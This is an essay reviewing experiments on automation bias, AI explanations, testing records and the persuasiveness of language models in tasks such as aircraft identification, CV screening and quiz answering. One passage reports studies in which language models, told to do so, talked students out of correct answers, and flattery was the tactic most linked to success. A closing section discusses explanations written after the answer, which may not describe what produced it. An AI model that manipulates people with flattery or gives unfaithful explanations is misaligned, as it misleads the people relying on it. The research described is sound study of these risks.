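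The difference between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores in their regression. But the practice scores came from only five yes-or-no pictures. Two people who each got four right may differ considerably in ability, and the adjustment will leave some of that difference in place. AI background had no measurable effect in the same regression. If knowing about AI protected the cadets, one would expect people with more AI background to make fewer errors, although a straight-line estimate could miss the curved relationship that Horowitz and Kahn found.

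The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That may be true of the average person, but their comparison group was people under 26 with a university education, who are among the most likely to have started using chatbots since. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of these tools. The comparison group also came from nine countries, while the cadets were at an American academy.

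The course director emailed 529 cadets, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 finished the survey. Those who volunteered may have been more interested in identifying aircraft than their classmates. But even the less interested cadets could expect to use aircraft identification systems in their careers, whereas members of the public had little reason to care whether a hypothetical plane was hostile.

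That sort of motivation may matter a lot. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the studies that found automation bias mostly used online workers or tasks in which participants had no stake. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

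Expertise protects people only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which summarises a talk on four studies, also describes physicians as still vulnerable to automation bias when a language model errs.

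The cadets were probably less prone to follow wrong advice than this sample of the public, and training is one plausible reason among several. A fairer test would assign half of a class to take an AI course before the experiment and the other half to take it afterwards. Governments already recommend training against automation bias, so it would be useful to measure how much it helps. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

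### What a testing record can do

Suppose a cadet is right with probability *p* and her adviser with probability *q*, and they make their mistakes independently. They disagree about an aircraft. As there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the adviser is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is above one-half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should therefore defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time, because the adviser has a 73% chance of being right when they disagree. She should keep her own answer if the adviser is right 60% of the time, since the adviser's chance of being right in a disagreement is then only 31%. Someone who is right 52% of the time should defer to both advisers.

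A testing record can supply *q*, unlike a reason for one answer. A cadet could read a persuasive account of why an aircraft is hostile without learning how often such accounts are correct. A record also helps people who can't judge the reasons, and it is still useful in the harder rounds, where the deciding feature may not be visible.

By this standard, the cadets' greater reliance on the adviser described as well tested was sensible, given what they knew. But it doesn't show that they were well calibrated. Both advisers were right half the time, so a cadet with 77% accuracy would have done best to ignore them, and a cadet who believed the description would have done worse than one who dismissed it.

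In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read five transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and half the groups learned how many. The researchers counted a switch only when the AI's guess differed from the participant's own.

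| Accuracy of the AI | Switched, accuracy undisclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 22% | 14% |
| **40%** | 24% | 17% |
| **60%** | 25% | 23% |

Without the record, people relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best. They expected any AI to be right about 60% of the time, so those with the worst one ended up less accurate than they had been on their own. Showing them the record prevented that loss, but did not significantly change reliance on the best AI, whose accuracy matched what people had expected.

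Even with the record, people were far from following the best policy. Those who knew they had the 60% AI would have got 60% right by following it every time, compared with about 37% on their own. They followed it much less often than that, apparently because they thought their own guesses were also about 60% accurate. They knew *q* from the record but were wrong about *p*. Similarly, participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were right only 37% of the time alone, yet fell far short of the AI's accuracy even when they had its answers and record. The aircraft experiment's practice rounds with feedback are a good remedy because they show people how accurate they are themselves.

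People may also respond more to being given a track record than to what it shows. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an experiment on spotting deception, people were more willing to accept a machine's predictions when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. The phrase "extensive testing" could have the same effect on someone who never asks about the results.

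People given a false accuracy figure for an AI are only partly misled by it. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), researchers told some participants that an AI was right 60% of the time when it was right 90% of the time, and told others the reverse. Participants agreed more with the more accurate AI even when they were told it was right only 60% of the time, so they were evidently judging some of its answers for themselves. But those correctly told that the AI was right 90% of the time still reached only 65% accuracy.

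A run of correct advice can also mislead people. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to make the AI credible, before the faulty ones began. Those ten were an accurate but short testing record, and they did not predict how the AI would perform on the next 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion. A testing record is reliable only while the cases stay like those in the test, which is presumably why Horowitz and Kahn's description included the words "under these conditions".

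Unlike an overall record, a program's confidence in each answer can help people decide when to trust it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people adjusted their trust from case to case when they saw how confident the AI was, but not when they saw explanations of individual predictions. Developers would need to test whether the confidence figures are accurate. They could also report test results by type of case. If a cadet knew that a program was right 95% of the time when the tail was visible and 60% when it was hidden, she could follow it in the first case and rely on her own judgment in the second.

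## Hiring decisions and wrong advice that comes with reasons

Unlike an overall testing record, a program's reasons might help people spot the particular answers it gets wrong. Hiring is a convenient setting for testing this because companies already use software to screen CVs. A recruiter who can see the CV, the job criteria and the program's reasons also has the information she needs to catch a mistake.

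Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments on CV screening with 1,403 students and human resources (HR) employees. They expected explanations to improve people's decisions but found almost no evidence that they did.

### Sixteen CVs

Each participant played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They judged 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria and marked each candidate suitable or unsuitable. The researchers had written the CVs so that half the candidates met the criteria, which gave every decision a correct answer. Participants began with two practice CVs and received detailed feedback on them.

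A control group worked without advice. Everyone else saw each CV with the result of a supposed pre-screening, which was right about three times in four. The researchers randomised which CVs came with wrong advice.

In the first two experiments, the advice came either from Julia Schmid, a recruiter who had just joined the company, or from AI-Hire, a program the company had just introduced. In the other three, all the advice came from AI-Hire, and some participants also saw an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, pooled across the different kinds of advice within each experiment.

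| Experiment | Participants | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schmid or AI-Hire, students** | 370 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| **Schmid or AI-Hire, HR employees** | 242 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| **Heatmaps, 60 seconds per CV** | 328 | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| **Heatmaps, no time limit** | 143 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| **Bar charts** | 320 | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

Right advice raised accuracy by three to eight percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by nine to 12. On these figures, advice had to be right more than 55% of the time to raise accuracy overall in the first heatmap experiment, and more than 79% of the time among the HR employees, who did no better with advice that was right 75% of the time than with none. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored about 75%, and no advised group averaged more than that.

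The paper counts every wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, which overstates the effect of the advice. In the first heatmap experiment, people who received wrong advice made 39 mistakes per 100 CVs, but the control group made 29 with no advice, so the advice caused only about ten of the 39. The researchers didn't ask participants to decide before seeing the advice, so nobody can tell which ten. Participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as correct advice they had followed, so they evidently hadn't noticed the error.

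### Julia Schmid and AI-Hire

Students made the correct decision 70.4% of the time with Schmid's advice and 67.4% of the time with the program's. Cecil and colleagues interpret this as a slight tendency towards algorithm aversion, since people seemed to benefit less from the program's advice.

Their regression suggests something closer to the opposite. Converted into percentages, its estimates of accuracy after right advice are 76% with Schmid and 74% with AI-Hire, compared with 62% and 55% after wrong advice. Most of the students' disadvantage with the program therefore came from cases in which it was wrong, where people who were averse to it should have done better. The evidence for either interpretation is weak, because the effect of the source was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes and experience, and they found no significant effect among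 the HR employees.

The first two experiments included a human adviser and the other three included explanations, but none had both. The series therefore can't show whether reasons change the human-machine gap. A further group could have seen a CV on which Schmid had marked the words behind her decision, and comparing this group with the heatmap group would have tested this.

### Heatmaps and bar charts

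AI-Hire's heatmap coloured words and phrases in the CV, using darker shades for those the program treated as more important. The researchers hoped that people would quickly see what the program had based its verdict on and notice when it was wrong.

In the first of these experiments, only the group with heatmaps did significantly better than the control group (74.4% against 70.6%). The group with bare advice scored 73.7%. The difference between the two advice groups, which measures the effect of the explanation, was not significant.

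Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming, and many complained that 60 seconds per CV was too short. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without a time limit, and then replaced the heatmaps with bar charts. Each bar showed how fully the candidate met one criterion, in green if fully met and in red if not. A row of green bars next to the verdict "unsuitable" should have made the error obvious.

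The next table shows results for right and wrong advice separately. The percentages of correct decisions are estimates from the paper's regressions for a typical participant and CV, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

| Explanation | Right advice, bare | Right advice, explained | Wrong advice, bare | Wrong advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap, 60 seconds** | 81% | 80% | 59% | 65% |
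| **Heatmap, no limit** | 77% | 80% | 67% | 60% |
| **Bar chart** | 78% | 80% | 64% | 65% |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw heatmaps did six points better than those who didn't if they were rushed, and seven points worse if they had unlimited time. Both differences could be due to chance, especially the second, since only 95 people in that experiment received any advice. Combining the three experiments gives an improvement of about two points, with a margin of error from three points worse to six points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

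Participants who saw the bar charts with wrong advice were more confident in their decisions, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the charts made the errors easier to find, so people felt surer when they overruled the program. If so, more of them should have reached the right decision, but accuracy rose by only one or two points. At least some of the extra confidence probably came from people who were wrong.

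A bar chart also saves little time for a recruiter who checks it. If a bar shows that a candidate has the required five years' experience, she can verify this only by finding the dates in the CV and adding them up, which is what she would have done without the program. Explanations are more likely to help when checking them is much quicker than doing the task.

### How a feature-based explanation is made

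The heatmaps and the highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel reviews are both feature-based explanations. A feature is one item of the input, such as a word in a CV or the mileage of a car. The explanation scores each feature by how far it moved the program towards its answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, distinguish between methods that calculate the scores using a model's internal workings and methods that need only its inputs and outputs. Two widely used tools of the second kind, LIME and SHAP, build a simpler model that imitates the original and take the scores from that.

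SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. An example is a program that estimates the probability that a used car is worth more than $15,000 (the numbers are invented). With no information about the car, its estimate is 50%. The estimate would be 70% given only the low mileage, 60% given only the brand, and 90% given both.

The low mileage adds 20 points if the program receives it first (from 50% to 70%) and 30 points if the program already has the brand (from 60% to 90%). SHAP gives it the average, 25 points. The brand adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 40, the difference between 50% and 90%.

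With more features, the rule averages over every order in which the program could learn them. The score φ of feature *i*, when there are *n* features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here *S* is a set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the program's estimate when given only those features. The sum covers every set *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the amount that feature *i* adds to the estimate.

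This calculation doesn't use the car's real price. The scores add up to the program's answer whether it is right or wrong, so a wrong answer gets as complete an explanation as a right one. Suppose someone typed the mileage as 20,000 when it is really 200,000. The program says the car is probably worth more than $15,000, and the explanation gives low mileage 25 points and the brand 15. A buyer would find that sensible, because low mileage does make a car more valuable, and he would have to look at the odometer to catch the mistake.

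Other errors are even harder to see. The program may give the brand too much weight even when the data are correct, and a buyer who doesn't already know the market can't tell that a score of 15 should have been 5. The simpler model may also imitate the original badly, and then the explanation is wrong about the program as well as the car. In a CV, the same phrases matter for accepting and rejecting a candidate, so a heatmap that darkens "quality management" and "four years" looks reasonable next to either decision.

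Feature scores are most useful when a program relies on something it obviously shouldn't, such as the ruler in a photograph of a mole. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested a similar case in which participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Participants overrode the AI more often when the explanations showed that it penalised borrowers for being female or non-White.

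Those participants did worse by the usual measure because they rejected the most profitable recommendations, but most people would say they made better decisions. Whether advice counts as right therefore depends on what the decision is supposed to achieve. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations.

### Reasons for turning down new ideas

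In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared feature-based explanations, examples of similar cases, and a combination of the two. None of the three improved reliance over advice without explanations on any of the study's measures. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the predictions easier to understand, but participants who saw them relied more on wrong recommendations.

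Reasons written in sentences, which language models now produce easily, may be even more persuasive. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

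Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. That figure measures the effect of having the AI's advice, not of the rationale. The researchers found that adding rationales increased compliance further without improving decision quality. Both groups with AI did better than the screeners who worked alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the recommendation itself.

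People complied more when a rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across the criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that an assessment is correct, because a system can make the same mistake about an idea under every criterion. Lane and colleagues also report signs that the rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. They present this as a concern, not an established result. It would be hard to establish because good ideas rejected at the first stage usually disappear.

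### The average over many experiments

A single experiment can easily miss a small benefit, so pooling experiments helps. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used tasks in which each decision was either correct or incorrect.

The effects are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores within the groups.

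| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI with explanations against no AI** | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **AI with explanations against the bare prediction** | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores typically vary by 12 percentage points around the average, 0.52 corresponds to about six points and 0.09 to about one. Nearly all of the gain in the top row therefore probably comes from the predictions rather than the explanations. The two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of the predictions' share. A developer who quoted only the top row could truthfully say that people decide considerably better with explainable AI, but would leave out how little of that gain probably comes from the explanations.

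Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, such as from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the program to give a different answer. Haag concludes that the value of an explanation depends on how well it suits the task, which is plausible, but the results give it only limited support. Most of the variation between studies came from five of the 68 comparisons, and the effects in the other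 63 were fairly consistent and small, at about 0.10. However, leaving out the extreme results always makes the rest look more uniform.

Average accuracy also can't show whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice. If an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, even a meaningless diagram. People could follow more wrong recommendations than before and still score higher overall. Cecil and colleagues report results for right and wrong advice separately, so their experiments are more informative on this point.

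The "no AI" groups had no adviser, and neither did the screeners who worked alone in the innovation experiment. Such studies can measure over-reliance on a machine, but not whether people would have relied as heavily on a colleague.

### Trust, responsibility and harmful switches

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), propose that explanations have two opposite effects on how carefully people examine an AI's recommendation. An explanation can help people examine the recommendation, but it can also make the AI seem competent and the decision feel like the AI's responsibility. People may then examine the recommendation less and follow it even when it is wrong.

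The researchers tested this with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half the participants saw SHAP explanations with the AI's answers. The AI was originally right 98% of the time, which left too few mistakes to study, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right on exactly half the cars. Participants did not find out during the experiment whether their answers were correct.

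Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off. The correlations in the paper imply that participants who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches each than those who didn't, but with 200 participants, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

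The paper instead bases its argument on a statistical model that links explanations to people's impressions of the AI, and those impressions to their behaviour. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more harmful switches. But among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

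In the model's standardised units, perceived transparency adds 0.211 to harmful switches through trust and 0.217 through responsibility. Its remaining direct effect is −0.255. The total is 0.173, so higher perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches overall.

Matschak and colleagues stress that trust and responsibility had no comparable effect on helpful switches. But the total effect of perceived transparency was almost the same for helpful switches (0.174) as for harmful ones (0.173). People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more often whether or not it was right. Explanations also raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so their effect on harmful switches through perceived transparency is very small, about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173).

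The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they only measured trust and the sense of responsibility, using a questionnaire after the last car. Participants who had changed several answers to match the AI's may have reported trusting it because that made sense of what they had just done. A stronger test would change people's sense of responsibility directly, for example by telling half of them that they would have to defend each decision to an expert. If explanations did less harm in that half, that would be much stronger evidence that responsibility partly accounts for the harm.

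### Learning the outcome

Participants in the car experiment could not discover that the AI was wrong half the time. The recruiters had feedback on only two practice CVs, which is hardly enough to learn when a program fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that studies typically give participants too little feedback, and that researchers have therefore underestimated the value of explanations.

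They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They measured synergy, which is how much better a person and an AI do together than the better of the two does alone. This is a harder standard than Haag's. If a person is right 70% of the time alone, an AI 80% and the two together 77%, the AI has helped the person, but the synergy is negative because the AI does better alone.

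Only ten of the 74 studies included outcome feedback, in which participants learn the correct answer after they decide. In studies with explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (−0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11). In studies with both, it tended to be positive (0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48), although the interval includes zero. The data favoured models with a feedback effect over models without one by about 21 to one. There was no evidence that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations.

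Explanations and feedback might work well together because an explanation shows a person what the program relied on and feedback shows whether the program was right, so over many cases she can connect the two. Someone judging used cars might notice that the program is nearly always right when its answer depends on mileage but wrong half the time when it depends on brand. She can then use the explanation for a new car to decide whether to be suspicious. With only feedback, she would learn the program's overall accuracy but have less to help her tell good answers from bad, and if she had only explanations, she wouldn't know that the answers based on brand were the unreliable ones. Feedback would also show her how accurate she is herself, as the practice rounds did in the aircraft experiment.

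The evidence that feedback has this effect is much weaker than the argument for it. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the reanalysis compares different experiments with different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy was positive when people outperformed the AI and negative when the AI outperformed them. If the studies with feedback used weaker AIs, that alone could produce the pattern. Only five publications combined explanations with feedback, and one of them supplied three of the seven tasks.

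If learning is the cause, synergy should start low and rise from case to case, but only three of the studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over the cases. The typical study in the set also had just 30 cases. An AI that is wrong a quarter of the time makes seven or eight mistakes in 30 cases, which gives people little chance to find a pattern in its mistakes.

Recruiters would have a harder time recognizing wrong advice than the participants in these experiments, because they may wait a year to find out whether a new employee is good. They also learn only about the people they hire. Someone will eventually notice if a program wrongly recommends a candidate, but the recruiter never hears of the mistake if the program wrongly rejects one and she goes to work elsewhere. A company could partly correct for this by interviewing a few randomly chosen candidates the program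 rejected and showing its recruiters the results alongside the program's original reasons.

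## Language models and long, fluent explanations

Lane and colleagues gave screeners written rationales, which increased compliance without improving decisions. A language model can produce such a rationale for any answer, in any length or tone, at almost no cost. If length and fluency are persuasive by themselves, people can come to rely on a model without being better able to judge its answers.

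### Short and long reasons for a forecast

Researchers studied the length of explanations well before language models could generate them. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision-support system), Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) showed 116 business students graphs of 30 stock prices. Each graph came with an explanation and a forecast for the next week. The forecast gave a single price and a range meant to contain the true price 95% of the time, and students could change either.

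Everyone saw the same forecasts, but the explanations came in four versions. They were short (about one line) or long (four or five lines), and confident ("certainly") or tentative ("may"). In the paper's example, the short version attributes a price rise to a new government subsidy and predicts a fall. The long version adds little except that the government announced the subsidy in week 20 and that the graph shows the rise.

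Students changed between 41% and 45% of the single prices, whichever version they read. With the ranges, length made no overall difference, but its effect depended on the tone. Students made the smallest changes after long, confident explanations, but they changed ranges least often after short, tentative ones. Both patterns are weak evidence because the analysis treated 3,480 decisions by 116 students as if each came from a different person.

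An explanation's usefulness seemed to matter more than its length. In one class, 47 students also rated the explanations. They changed 27% of the single-price forecasts when they found the explanation helpful and 55% when they found it misleading. Gönül and colleagues conclude that designers should worry about the information in an explanation, not its length. But students may have called an explanation misleading because they already disliked the forecast.

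### Confidence in a language model's answers

Explanation length had a clearer effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the main experiments, 301 people read multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

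The researchers could also read off the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Users don't normally see this number. To compare it with people's estimates, they first measured calibration error. They sorted answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

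Here nₘ is the number of answers in band *m* and N is the total. If people are 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that band has a gap of 30 points. The error was much larger for people than for the models, mainly because people overestimated the models on the exam questions.

Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they typically do would have been too optimistic.

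The second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if people guess and 1 if they rate every right answer above every wrong one. The measure doesn't depend on how accurate people think the model is overall.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, exam questions** | 0.75 | 0.59 |
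| **PaLM2, exam questions** | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **GPT-4o, trivia** | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations failed to pass most of it on.

In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, with no explanation. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). The data favoured no difference in discrimination by about four to one.

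Steyvers and colleagues think people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue, which is the peripheral route in the elaboration likelihood model. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the explanations on their content. On the exam questions, they chose the language model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the language model on the same questions.

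### Neutral reasons and propaganda

An explanation can also be persuasive without being longer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time.

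Each task had four versions, with 40 people in each. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had requested in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The three kinds of explanation were similar in length. Participants made 20 decisions and learned the correct answer after each one.

Accuracy didn't change measurably as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted it would fall. Reliance did change, but not in the order they expected. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase with persuasive explanations was less certain (p = 0.09), and propaganda produced no clear increase. Neutral explanations therefore seem to have increased reliance at least as much as the more rhetorical ones.

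Marusich and colleagues also compared reliance on right and wrong predictions in exploratory analyses. They hadn't committed to these analyses beforehand, so any patterns are more likely to be due to chance. Every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more.

The analysis of response times was also exploratory. People who read propaganda took the longest to decide, and their times varied widely. Timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the wait for the text to appear doesn't explain the delay. These participants may have been rereading the explanation, or deciding how to treat a prediction that came with such an odd argument.

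These participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination that Berger and colleagues considered most promising. It didn't help here, but each person saw only about six wrong predictions.

### ChatGPT, students and linguists

None of those three experiments had a human adviser. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared ChatGPT with human advisers. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. Humans wrote ten, the early language model GPT-2 wrote ten, and the rest were mixtures. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw an adviser's estimate without any reasons for it, and then answered again.

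The main experiment had 87 students. The researchers added another 133 in 2025, some of whom received advice from university linguists.

| Adviser | Sessions | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 2023–24 | 0.59 |
| **Fellow students** | 2023–24 | 0.33 |
| **Linguists** | 2025 | 0.55 |
| **ChatGPT** | 2025 | 0.51 |
| **Students from earlier sessions** | 2025 | 0.32 |

Students gave ChatGPT's advice far more weight than advice from other students, although it was hardly more accurate. On a scale where a perfect estimate scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 60, ChatGPT's advice averaged 72.1 and the other students' advice averaged 71.9. In the 2025 sessions, students relied slightly more on linguists than on ChatGPT, even though the linguists' estimates were somewhat less accurate (69.2 against 72.2). The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, but the students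 they advised didn't know that.

So people may favour a machine over their peers even before it explains anything, though human specialists do better, as they did with the soldiers and auditors.

In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability. A language model then tried to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most sure of, in which their confidence averaged 95%. It succeeded 42% of the time in a conversation and 17% when it could send only one line naming the wrong answer. The two conditions differed in more than length, because in a conversation the model could also answer objections and flatter the student. Across the paper's experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

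Another experiment put GPT-5 against human advisers. The researchers assigned each adviser an answer to defend and didn't tell the 263 decision-makers which kind of adviser they had. Over all five conversations, GPT-5 won agreement 83% of the time and the humans 65%. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the decision-maker:

| Adviser | Persuaded people of the right answer | Persuaded people of the wrong answer |
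|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 78% | 63% |
| **Human** | 65% | 33% |

GPT-5's lead over the human advisers was 13 points when it was right and 30 points when it was wrong, although the difference between those leads could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The human advisers had to improvise, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Because the advice differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of whether the adviser was a human or a machine. About half the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the rest of that group, which suggests that the writing mattered more than the source.

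Longer advice isn't always more influential. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some got no advice. Those who got advice knew whether it came from ChatGPT or a person. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 65. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but planned to donate about the same amount: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

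One reason may be that the advisers rarely pushed anyone to change. ChatGPT endorsed what people already intended in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. When either suggested an amount, the average was about £36. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, told their advisers to persuade. The donation experiment is also a clear case of trust without reliance.

### The same text under different labels

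In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) varied only the label on a text. Each of 1,601 Americans read an argument by GPT-4o for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

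The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this by about one point compared with the human label (95% confidence interval: a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8), so it may have removed nearly a third of the arguments' effect or none of it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, evidence-based writing may be persuasive whoever wrote it. That would fit the auditors' similar adjustments after a detailed memo, but nobody in this experiment saw a brief version, so it can't show that detail removed a difference between the labels.

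Labels seem to affect ratings more easily. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. Relabelling the expert's advice made comparatively little difference. In the experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, whether the named source was a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and only about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.

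Licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice, yet about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. They may have been biased towards experts, or they may have first decided which advice was better and then assumed an expert wrote it.

Researchers could test whether length alone closes the human-machine gap by repeating Commerford and Holman's design with padding instead of reasons in the long memo. People would read the memo under both the human and machine labels.

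### Reasons written after the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Readers tend to assume explanations are faithful, but a language model's explanation can be fluent, relevant and even correct without being so.

One reason to doubt a model's explanation of its answer is that the model may write it after answering. Steyvers and colleagues recorded the model's answer to each exam question before asking it to explain that answer, and Marusich and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give its prediction first. An explanation written after an answer can't have caused it. The explanation may still describe the causes accurately, but the model generates each word to fit the preceding text, which includes the answer. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that this makes explanations more assertive than the model's confidence warrants.

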